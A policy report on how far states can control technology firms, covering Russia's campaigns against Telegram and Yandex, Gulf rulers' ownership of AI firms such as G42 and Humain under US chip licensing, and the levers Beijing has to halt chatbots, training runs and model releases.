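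The buyers were a group of Yandex's Russian managers, a fund owned by the oil company Lukoil, and the companies of three businessmen. None had a controlling stake, and no state body was among them. But a government commission had to approve the sale, and the new owners live and do business in Russia, where the state can pressure them. By July 2024 the Dutch parent had received $2.8 billion in cash and 162.5 million of its own shares, according to Yandex's *YNV announces successful completion of the divestment of its Russia-based businesses* (2024).

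### Why the 2018 block on Telegram failed

Durov launched Telegram in 2013. In April 2018, a Moscow court ordered operators to block it because the company refused to give the FSB the keys to its users' messages.

Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, kept a list of banned internet addresses, and operators had to block traffic to them. But Telegram rented servers from Amazon and Google, so it could move to new addresses and send them to users' apps through phone notifications. Roskomnadzor then blocked whole ranges of cloud addresses, about 18 million at the peak. Thousands of other companies used the same ranges, so online shops, games and the Kremlin museums' ticket sales stopped working properly. Most Telegram users could still connect, sometimes through proxies, which relay traffic through another server.

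Roskomnadzor lifted the block on Telegram in June 2020, citing Durov's willingness to help fight terrorism. By then the block had failed, and government bodies were publishing coronavirus news on the app. Durov said Telegram had at least 30 million Russian users, twice as many as in 2018. Its worldwide audience had also doubled, so the block seems to have had almost no effect on its growth in Russia.

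### Filters inside the network

A law that took effect in November 2019 gave the state the infrastructural power it had lacked. It required operators to install filtering equipment that Roskomnadzor controls remotely. The equipment uses deep packet inspection, which identifies a service by the size, order and format of its data packets, so it doesn't need to decrypt messages or know a server's address in advance.

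The first large-scale use, in March 2021, went badly. Roskomnadzor slowed Twitter by targeting any address containing "t.co", Twitter's link shortener, which also slowed sites such as microsoft.com and reddit.com. By 2024 the regulator could slow YouTube without comparable damage to other sites. Slowing works well against video, which is unwatchable without a fast connection, and it let officials deny that they had banned anything. They blamed Google for neglecting its equipment in Russia, which Google denied.

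Roskomnadzor restricted WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025, beginning with voice calls, and announced tighter limits on Telegram in February 2026. Engineers who run proxies for Telegram users disguised the traffic as ordinary web browsing, but since April 2026 the filters have recognized much of it because Telegram's app opens an encrypted connection slightly differently from a browser. *Прокси для Telegram живут считаные минуты. РКН вышел на новый уровень блокировок* (Antipov, 2026) describes users' reports from November that even new private proxies stopped working within minutes, while websites on the same server stayed available. If these reports are typical, Roskomnadzor has largely learned to block Telegram without blocking other websites, which it failed to do in 2018, but nobody has independently measured how often proxies fail this quickly.

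Legal pressure has achieved less because Telegram's management and money are abroad. In July 2026 the FSB charged Durov with aiding terrorism, which can carry a life sentence, according to Associated Press' *Russia charges Telegram founder Pavel Durov with aiding terrorism* (2026). By December Telegram owed more than 59 million roubles in overdue fines, only about $710,000, according to ComNews' *В России долги Telegram по штрафам превысили 59 млн руб* (2026). No law forbids Russians to use the app.

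### Did users move to Max?

The state's preferred replacement is Max, a messenger that also handles payments and government services. VK launched it in 2025, and since September of that year sellers have had to install it on new phones. Max's stated policy is to give user data to the authorities on request.

The research companies Digital Budget and Mediascope differ widely on how many people switched. *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (CNews, 2026) reports Digital Budget's figures, and *Max обошел Telegram по охватам и стал самым популярным мессенджером в России* (Проскура, 2026) reports Mediascope's.

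| Users in Russia (millions) | Telegram | WhatsApp | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Budget, monthly on Android, September 2025 | 91 | 82 | – |
| Digital Budget, monthly on Android, September 2026 | 114 | 57.9 | – |
| Mediascope, monthly on all devices, June 2026 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 86.2 |
| Mediascope, daily on all devices, June 2026 | 35.4 | 23.6 | 69 |

Digital Budget's latest Telegram figure probably counts some people more than once, since Russia has about 146 million inhabitants, including small children and many iPhone owners. Mediascope's estimates are more plausible. CNews also gives January audiences of 96 million for Telegram and 89.4 million for WhatsApp. These must come from a different source than Digital Budget, which shows WhatsApp's audience shrinking every month until July. If the January figures are comparable with Mediascope's, Telegram lost about 21% of its monthly users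 in five months and WhatsApp about 29%.

Daily use probably fell further. On an average day in June, 47% of Telegram's monthly users opened the app, compared with 80% for Max. This would help explain why *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* (Antipov, 2026) put the falls at nearly half that month. Many people seem to have kept Telegram but opened it less often, perhaps because connecting had become a nuisance.

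Max has kept growing even though Apple and Google removed it from their app stores in the summer of 2026. Its daily audience passed 90 million in October, according to CNews' *Ежедневная аудитория Max превысила 90 миллионов пользователей* (2026). The company's count of 140 million installations includes other former Soviet states, and the audience figure may too.

Some Russians who have Max still use other messengers. Reuters' *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones* (2026) describes an interior designer who keeps Max on a second phone because she fears surveillance. She uses a VPN to reach WhatsApp, but turns the VPN off to buy a train ticket because the railway's website rejects VPN users. In March 2026, Russians downloaded the five most popular VPN apps 9.2 million times from Google's store, 14 times as often as a year earlier. Advertisers increased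 their spending on Telegram even after the competition authority declared advertising there illegal, because nobody had yet fined them, according to CNews' *Блокировки нипочем. Рекламодатели увеличивают бюджеты в Telegram* (2026).

State-linked owners assembled their majority in VK in about a week. Eight years after it first tried to block Telegram, and with much better equipment, the state had reduced the app's use but was still far from ending it.

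### Turning off the mobile internet

Regional and security officials can also shut down mobile internet entirely. They have done so often since 2025, usually on the grounds that Ukrainian drones use mobile networks to navigate. A VPN provider counted 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026, some lasting two or three days (Pedler, 2026, *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*). The provider sells a way round the restrictions, so it benefits from publicity about them. But *Россияне массово отказываются от мобильного интернета* (CNews, 2026) reports that mobile traffic fell by as much as 40% in some regions in the first half of the year, a drop that is hard to explain without frequent outages.

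During a shutdown, phones can usually reach only a "white list" of approved sites. Some of these sites carried banned material, including advertisements for VPNs, and in August the digital ministry began acting against them, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026).

Shutdowns repeat the main fault of the 2018 block on a larger scale, since they cut off everyone to stop a few. They have disrupted banking, transport and online shopping. The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026) found that even regional governors and pro-war reporters, who rarely criticize the state, objected. According to the state pollster, Putin's approval fell from 75.1% in February 2026 to 65.6% in April. Higher prices, taxes and war weariness probably contributed too. The government still kept tightening its controls before and after September's parliamentary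 election, which suggests it considered the discontent manageable.

### What the industry lost

Yandex's value shows roughly how much of the damage came from the war and how much from the state's own rules. The company was worth about $30 billion in November 2021. By January 2024 its market value was $10.2 billion, although American technology shares had nearly returned to their 2021 peak. Most of the roughly $20 billion loss came from the war and sanctions. The discount the state forced on the sale then cost the sellers about another $5 billion. The state's rules may account for more of the damage, because investors who expected a forced sale would already have pushed the price down.

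Russia's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, or 10% of Russian technology companies' workforce, had left the country that year and not returned. Many left just after Russia invaded Ukraine in February or when the government began drafting men in September. Most still worked remotely for Russian employers, so the companies initially lost fewer workers than the country did.

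Some of the most valuable people and projects left for good. Yandex's Dutch parent, which renamed itself Nebius, kept about 1,300 staff, a data centre in Finland and four young businesses, including an AI cloud service and a developer of self-driving cars. In September 2025 Nebius signed a $17.4 billion contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing, worth more than three times the price of Yandex's entire Russian business. Sanctions explain most of this loss, because Nebius could not have bought the necessary Nvidia chips or won such a customer if it were based in Moscow. Telegram is a better example of what a country can lose through state pressure alone. Durov left Russia before the main Western sanctions, and by 2025 his company had more than a billion users, most of them outside Russia.

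In 2022, Russian AI developers were not far behind the leading developers. That June, Yandex published a language model with 100 billion parameters, among the largest freely downloadable at the time. It had trained the model for 65 days on 800 Nvidia chips. The United States and its allies then cut off Russia's legal supply of advanced chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped making processors for Russian designers. Russian companies can still buy some chips through intermediaries, but at higher prices and in uncertain quantities.

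In early 2025 Yandex built its best model, YandexGPT 5 Pro, by starting from a model Alibaba had trained. In November 2025 Sber released a version of its GigaChat model with 702 billion parameters. Sber trained it from scratch, but used a design close to one DeepSeek had published 11 months earlier. Both companies' models work well in Russian, but neither company is among the leading developers.

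Sanctions and the loss of staff explain this decline better than state control. The state already had considerable influence over Yandex when it trained its 2022 model. Chinese developers also face heavy political control and American chip restrictions, yet Yandex chose to build on one of their models. But China has far more engineers, capital and domestic chips, so its industry could withstand this control more easily.

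State control has not made VK a strong company either, even though officials have restricted its main foreign rivals. VK lost 94.9 billion roubles in 2024, partly because of high interest rates on its debt. In July 2026 the European Union imposed sanctions on VK and the company behind Max, citing the app's surveillance tools, according to CNews' *Мессенджер «Макс» попал под санкции «за шпионаж». VK тоже зацепило* (2026). Max's usefulness to the security services will therefore make it harder to sell abroad.

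## Can the Gulf monarchies steer the AI companies they own?

Ruling families in the Gulf, and the funds they run, have owned much of the region's AI industry from the start, so they can direct companies through their boards. The Russian state, by contrast, had to push owners out of VK and Yandex before it could direct those companies. The largest Gulf programmes are in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Both run mainly on American chips, which gives the US government some influence over what the companies do.

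### Who controls the companies

Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed is president of the UAE, a federation of seven emirates, and ruler of Abu Dhabi, the emirate with most of the oil. His brother Sheikh Tahnoun is the national security adviser and controls the AI company G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Tahnoun also chairs MGX, a state-backed fund that invests in AI, and the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy. MGX's vice chair, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, runs the Abu Dhabi wealth fund Mubadala, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025).

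The president can therefore settle a goal with his brother, who can pass it directly to G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. They publish no record of such conversations, so outsiders have to infer the orders from what the companies do. The family shares ownership of G42 with Mubadala, Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

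The chain of control is even shorter in Saudi Arabia. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who governs the country day to day, chairs the Public Investment Fund, its main sovereign wealth fund. The fund owns Humain, an AI company that he launched in May 2025 and also chairs. Humain builds data centres and develops Allam, an Arabic language model. Its technology partners include Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

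### G42's break with China

In 2023, G42 bought servers and other data-centre equipment from Huawei, had business ties to the Chinese genetics company BGI and owned about $100 million of ByteDance shares. American officials feared that China was using G42 to spy and to obtain American technology. That summer and autumn, the United States began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to much of the Middle East, including the UAE.

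In December 2023, Xiao announced that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware. "We cannot work with both sides," he told the Financial Times, as Fortune (2023) reported. G42's investment arm said in February 2024 that it had sold its Chinese holdings, including the ByteDance shares. By April, the company had removed its Huawei equipment and moved work onto Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion and gained a board seat and the right to audit how G42 used its technology.

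The change took about four months from Xiao's announcement. By contrast, Alibaba and Tencent were still planning large purchases of Nvidia chips more than a year after Beijing began to discourage them. G42 had a single chairman who was also the country's security chief, and it could buy better equipment from the United States. Xiao said his Chinese partners were "not leaders" in AI. The case is good evidence that a state can quickly redirect a company it owns, but much weaker evidence that it could make the company accept an inferior product.

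The demand came from Washington, and Abu Dhabi's leaders could only choose how to respond to it. Xiao said the American government and G42's American partners had given him the impression that the company had to be very cautious, and that it could not deepen those relationships while working with Chinese suppliers.

The break with China was not complete either. Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investor linked to Tahnoun, reportedly took over managing the fund that had held G42's shares in Chinese companies. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on an Alibaba model. Because Alibaba had published its model's weights, they could use it without a contract or shipment that American officials could block.

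In 2025, by contrast, the Trump administration encouraged the Emirati investor MGX to join the buyers of TikTok's American business, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle, Silver Lake, MGX Weigh 45% TikTok Stake, Board Seats* (2025). MGX took 15% of the business less than two years after G42 sold its shares in ByteDance, the company that created TikTok.

### Chip licences with an expiry date

In May 2025, the US and UAE governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation and announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would lead with American partners. The UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. Fortune (2025) reported that negotiators were discussing imports of 500,000 advanced chips a year until 2027, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

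G42 waited longer than its American partners. That October, the United States approved chip exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, while G42 was still negotiating, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. In November, the Commerce Department authorized up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain.

By February 2026, G42 had agreed to build a system that would let American officials check whether anyone was using its computers in the UAE in breach of export rules. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, described it to Congress as "unprecedented". Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reports that the UAE's ambassador to Washington said the first chips under the 2025 agreement arrived in May, a year after the announcement.

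In July the Commerce Department removed the licence requirement for many buyers. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) specifies which buyers are exempt.

| Buyer in the UAE | Access to advanced AI chips since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | No licence needed |
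| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Licence needed, but officials intend to review applications favourably |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed unless Washington approves them |

American officials treat the Emirati government and its companies very differently, even though the same people run both. G42 and Core42 can keep their status after April 2027 only if they become American companies or the US commerce secretary approves a new application. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 declined to comment, and nobody has made a final decision.

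Saudi Arabia did not receive the same upgrade (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*), so Humain still depends on individual licences.

The UAE also has ways to influence the US government. Investors linked to the UAE put half a billion dollars into World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before Donald Trump's second inauguration. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* describes Tahnoun as the backer and lists at least ten later American policy decisions that benefited the UAE. MGX also used the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Helberg rejected the suggestion of a trade, arguing that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. No investigation has found wrongdoing. But if personal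 deals helped the UAE get its licences, a later president or Congress could revoke those licences just as easily.

### How much have they built?

The announced projects are far larger than anything running so far.

| Project | Planned size | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus | 5 gigawatts | Officials are considering spreading it over several sites |
| Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase | 1 gigawatt, $30 billion | Under construction, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
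| Humain's overall plan | More than 6 gigawatts | Raising money from outside investors |
| Humain and xAI | 500 megawatts | Announced in November 2025 |
| Humain and Nvidia | Up to 84 megawatts | First phase due in late 2026 |

The plans depend heavily on future American decisions. Humain and Nvidia intend to use about 27,000 chips in their 84 megawatts of capacity, or about 3.1 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the 35,000 chips that Washington authorized for Humain in 2025 would need about 109 megawatts, less than 2% of Humain's planned 6 gigawatts. Humain also said it wanted to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times the number authorized.

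AMD systems in Saudi Arabia are already serving Humain's customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), which carries the companies' own announcement. But much of the new capacity is for Americans. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts planned with Nvidia will go to an unnamed American customer.

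Chip supply also became less certain in November 2026, when Jensen Huang's departure as Nvidia's chief executive gave members of Congress a new argument for tighter export controls. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, reports that Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expects Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but announce fewer new ones.

### The war with Iran

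The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location, which was not publicly known. The site is near an air base that houses American troops.

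According to The Straits Times, Emirati officials now expect to replace most of the single campus with a network of sites around the country. They are considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. Construction of the first phase continues with some extra protection, and G42 says the work is on schedule.

The war also improved the UAE's position in Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) explicitly linked the July upgrade to Emirati support during the campaign against Iran. The conflict therefore made data centres in the UAE more dangerous to run, but it also made chips for them easier to buy. Neither government slowed its plans because of the war, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026).

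### Saudi Arabia's abandoned building sites

Saudi Arabia has shown that a state can stop a huge project it owns when money runs short. The Public Investment Fund is the main backer of Neom, a development zone on the Red Sea coast. Its centrepiece was The Line, two parallel mirrored buildings meant to stretch 170 kilometres and house nine million people. In 2024 planners reportedly cut the part due by 2030 to 2.4 kilometres, and in 2025 most construction stopped while the fund reviewed the project. In January 2026 the authorities also suspended work on the Mukaab, a 400-metre cube in Riyadh.

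Oil revenue had fallen short, and the projects cost far more than expected. The cuts didn't need a parliamentary vote. The fund was both the client and the main source of money, so work ended when it stopped paying. None of the difficulties that weakened China's bans applied, because nobody could build a section of The Line in secret and no customers were waiting for it.

But the decision came late. The crown prince had announced The Line in January 2021, and tens of billions of dollars went into Neom before he accepted that it was unaffordable. A leaked internal audit reportedly found that some managers had manipulated the project's finances to make the costs look reasonable. A ruler can stop a company he owns, but he still relies on its managers for the information he needs to decide when to do so.

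The shortage of money has affected AI too, though less severely. Hancock (2026) reports in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that Humain is preparing to sell shares to the public and seeking billions in new capital, initially $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, while the kingdom limits its spending. The government appears to be shifting its ambitions from construction to computing, and has reportedly considered turning part of Neom into a data-centre hub. The construction cuts are therefore a poor guide to how it would treat a safety warning about AI, because stopping The Line saved the state money, while stopping Humain would mean giving up an industry that it hopes will replace some of its oil income.

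### Could they restrain AI?

Perhaps a dozen people could end the development of large AI models in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The main developers are G42, Humain and a few state research institutes and universities, and their leaders answer to the ruling families. Many of their researchers are foreigners who need a visa to stay. A decision to stop training would probably take effect within days, and there is no independent court to hear an appeal.

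Halting AI development in the Gulf would make little difference to frontier AI elsewhere. The most capable models come from American and Chinese companies, and the Gulf's developers often build on their work. Foreign researchers who lost their jobs could find work abroad. MGX has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but its minority stakes do not let it decide what those companies train. It could refuse to invest more unless they paused, but other investors would probably replace it.

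The two governments have more influence through their control of electricity and buildings. Abu Dhabi could physically cut the power to a data centre in minutes, including one that serves OpenAI. But much of the planned capacity seems to be for running finished models. The campus's backers advertise fast service to nearly half of the world's population, who live within 3,200 kilometres of it, and Larry Ellison of Oracle has promised enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and business to the best models. A shutdown would therefore interrupt users more than it would delay research. The UAE would also risk its chip supply and its relationship with the United States, which helps to defend it.

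The governments could instead undermine limits on AI development in other countries by offering cheap power and land to developers who faced them at home. But as long as these projects use American chips, Washington can block further shipments to them. The monitoring system at G42, which is now meant to detect unauthorized access, could also help to enforce a limit on training, but officials would need to know what the authorized users were training as well.

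The rulers' direct control may weaken as they seek chips and money. If G42 sells a majority stake to American companies, Sheikh Tahnoun would lose the power to order it to stop as its controlling owner. He would have to rely on the state's power over companies operating in the UAE and on the new owners' cooperation. Humain's listing would have a smaller effect if the Public Investment Fund kept most of the shares, but the crown prince would then have to deal with outside shareholders who had invested expecting the company to grow.

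## Which parts of frontier AI could Beijing switch off?

Halting AI development in the Gulf would barely affect the frontier, but China trains some of the world's most capable models. No single order would stop that work, because different officials control the companies, skilled people, chips and electricity it depends on. Different officials also control its main products, which are public services and model weights (the trained parameters that make a model run).

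### Public services

The CAC, China's internet regulator, can stop a public chatbot more easily than any other part of frontier AI. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, created a compulsory registration system that it later adapted for generative AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Under Article 17 of the 2023 Interim Measures, a company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. This covers almost any public chatbot. Under a technical standard, companies must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

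In practice, companies wait for registration before launching, so the CAC could block new chatbots by no longer registering them, much as regulators froze robotaxi permits. It can also act on services already running. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that some large platforms suspended their role-play chatbots while they reviewed new rules on humanlike AI. During the national university entrance exams in June 2025, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot all turned off a popular function, answering questions from photographs, across the country for the same few days, though no order was published.

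Some users would get around a ban by reaching foreign chatbots through a VPN or running a downloaded model on their own machines. Article 2 of the measures leaves a much larger gap, because it exempts AI that developers do not offer to the public in China. A company could train the most capable model in the country and use it internally without registering it.

This gap was probably deliberate. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the measures give the public little protection and do more to help the AI industry. Refusing to register chatbots could still discourage training by cutting off the income that pays for it. But that would not stop every developer, since DeepSeek trained R1 with money from its founder's hedge fund.

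### Companies and their founders

Perhaps a dozen Chinese companies train models near the frontier, so officials can speak to all of them in a few meetings. By July 2026, officials had talked with companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about possible limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). These companies have offices, staff and bank accounts in China, so they are very unlikely to defy the government openly.

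Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, shows that moving abroad does not necessarily put a company out of the Chinese government's reach. Its founders started it in Beijing, launched the agent in early 2025 and moved to Singapore that July. In December Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would close its operations in China.

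China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would investigate whether Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus complied with Chinese law. The government also barred Manus's two co-founders from leaving the country, the Financial Times reported. On 27 April the NDRC, the economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw, in a one-line statement. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the decision came from the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, which gave no reasons.

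China decided to block Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus after the deal had gone through. Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team and investors such as Tencent had received their money, so it was unclear how Meta could reverse the purchase (Gordon, 2026, *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*). But in August Manus declared that the arrangement was over and that it was independent again (荣, 2026, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*).

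Beijing undid a completed sale between two foreign companies within about four months of its order, but it had unusual leverage. The founders were in China, where the exit and entry law lets ministries stop citizens from leaving if they might endanger national security. A founder who stayed abroad would have been harder to pressure. Meta also had a reason to cooperate, since it earned more than $18 billion from advertisers based in China in 2024. Even so, the order could not undo whatever Meta's engineers had already learned.

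The Manus case is weaker evidence that Beijing could stop AI research. Manus built its agent largely on other companies' models, and the NDRC changed the company's ownership but did not tell it to stop work.

The order did affect other companies. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that Chinese founders cancelled plans to move abroad or raise money in the United States and Europe. Bloomberg reported that Beijing was considering whether to require AI companies to get approval before seeking American investment, and that Moonshot and ByteDance had received warnings. State Council rules on outbound investment followed on 1 July. Gordon suggests that some founders may now start their companies abroad, which would leave Beijing with less control over the next generation of developers.

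### Chips, data centres and electricity

A large training run is difficult to hide because it needs so many chips in one place. Beijing's draft export controls use 10²⁶ calculations as one mark of a leading model. An Nvidia H100 or H200 chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, so a run of that size takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

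A developer would need about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts. ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 H200s by August 2026. With those chips, either company would need more than nine months to do the same work.

Officials can intervene before a data centre opens or while it is running. NDRC rules from 2023 require an energy review for any project that will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year. That is an average draw of less than 0.6 megawatts, so every large AI data centre needs a review. State-owned companies run the power grid and could disconnect a site in minutes, as they did with bitcoin mines in Sichuan in 2021. Beijing is not known to have used either method to stop a training run.

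Cutting power to a data center would be a crude way to stop AI training, because it could also shut down services that hospitals, banks and government offices use. The same chips can train a new model or run a finished one, and a power meter does not reliably show which they are doing. To stop only the training, officials would need the operator's records and staff who could understand them. No Chinese body yet combines that expertise with authority over the whole field.

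Local governments might do little to help Beijing enforce a ban. Provinces do most of the energy reviews, and the Carnegie Endowment says provinces and cities have competed since 2017 to become AI centres, offering subsidies to companies and skilled workers. If officials have paid for a data centre and it stands idle, their area loses jobs and tax revenue. Fuzhou's leaders hid a bitcoin mine by calling it a big-data business, and a banned training run would be easier to disguise because it really would be in a data centre.

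Smuggling makes it harder for Beijing to know where the chips are. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Beijing had little reason to stop them because they were evading American law, so the smuggling doesn't show that Beijing was unable to stop it. But buyers of smuggled chips avoid leaving records, and a government that later wanted to count every large cluster would first have to find the ones these buyers had built.

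Chinese developers can also train models abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives of training data, to build a model on rented Nvidia servers. Beijing can order the company in China to stop, but it cannot cut the power to a building in Malaysia, so it would depend on the company's honesty or on help from the Malaysian government.

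The American rule of November 2026, which restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, may unintentionally give Beijing more control. Companies that can no longer rent Nvidia chips overseas have to train in China, increasingly on chips from Huawei and a few other domestic suppliers. ETO's *U.S. takes a cut of H200 sales* (2026) reports that Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, announced Chinese hardware and software for training without foreign chips in December 2025. If most Chinese training moves to such systems, officials could slow it by limiting how many chips a handful of manufacturers deliver, though this would not affect chips already installed.

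### Published weights

Beijing cannot recall a model once its developer has published the weights. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.6 terabytes at one byte each and fit on an ordinary hard drive. DeepSeek released them under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute them. Officials could make DeepSeek and Chinese download sites delete their copies, but they could not reach copies on private computers or foreign servers.

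Many organizations outside China now rely on Chinese open-weight models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls them "unavoidable" in the global market. Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models, used one from Z.AI to investigate an intrusion in July 2026 because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports experts' concern that people can modify and pass on open-weight models with little oversight. People can retrain these models to remove their safety limits without the developer's permission or knowledge.

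The developer still chooses when to publish, so Beijing's best opportunity to intervene is just before a release. Withholding new weights would leave the public with older models, which would matter less as the frontier advanced. But outsiders could keep improving those models after the last release.

### The October 2026 draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* shows that the government had already used the list in July 2025 to cover methods of making lithium-ion batteries.

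According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology in models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of high-performance agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. It would also prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code. Large models would need a licence if they used at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable. 荣 applied these three conditions to four Chinese models.

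| Model | Why it meets the conditions | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | More than 2 trillion parameters | Published version exempt |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion parameters | Published version exempt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Ranked in the top ten | Exempt, because the weights are public |
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion parameters | Licence needed, because Baidu has not published it |

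The exemptions are very broad. The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers, or access to a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface. A commerce ministry spokesperson said in published answers to reporters that companies would get automatic licences, approved more or less on application, to publish AI technology openly or to use it in computing centres that they build and run abroad. Beijing would thus ease two of the main ways the technology leaks out, though it would have a record of them.

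Since 16 October, companies have had to register before selling a listed technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad or coming under foreign control. This rule would have covered the Manus sale. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. On 22 October an account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Both finished within six days of the rule taking effect, which suggests that officials were not using registration to delay releases.

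Officials could make the system much stricter without new legislation by no longer granting licences automatically. Every developer would then need permission to publish a leading model. They have considered going that far. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks that began in June 2026, with options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

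Even then, the controls would affect only what leaves the country. A company could still train a model of any size and use it in China. But the draft gives officials a technical definition of a leading model, which they would need for any limit on training. The ranking condition would be hard to apply to training, because nobody knows how a model will rank until its developer has trained it.

### Products, training runs and research

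A ban would probably have very different results for a public product, a large training run and research spread among many small groups, judging by what made earlier bans easier or harder to enforce.

| | Public chatbot | Large training run in China | Dispersed research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | A few large companies serve most users | Perhaps a dozen companies | Thousands of researchers |
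| Visibility | Complete | High power use, but easy to confuse with other computing | Low |
| Mobility | Users can switch to foreign or downloaded models | Low for the site, higher for the work | High |
| Demand | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Local officials' interest | Weak | Strong | Moderate |
| Likely time to stop it | Hours or days | Days at known sites, months to check for others | Years, and never completely |
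| Main legal authority | 2023 Interim Measures | General security and energy rules | Ethics review |

A halt to public chatbots would resemble the order that stopped Ant's share listing, because only a few companies would have to obey and anyone could see whether they had. It would also be the least useful kind of halt if the danger came from a model still in the laboratory.

Large training runs would be harder to stop than Ant but easier to stop than bitcoin mining. The leadership could telephone every major developer in an afternoon, and most would probably comply within days because they could not risk their other businesses. Checking compliance would take longer, because inspectors would have to visit data centres, compare chip purchases with power use and examine records of overseas rentals. Repeated central inspections improved compliance with pollution rules and might work here too,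 although inspectors can measure pollution more easily than they can determine what a calculation is for.

A limit on large runs would also miss some capable models. DeepSeek trained V3, which was close to the best models at the end of 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia chips in under two months. The training used about 3% as many calculations as the draft export threshold and drew roughly 3 megawatts. As developers find more efficient methods, officials would have to keep lowering the threshold, and they would have more sites to inspect each time.

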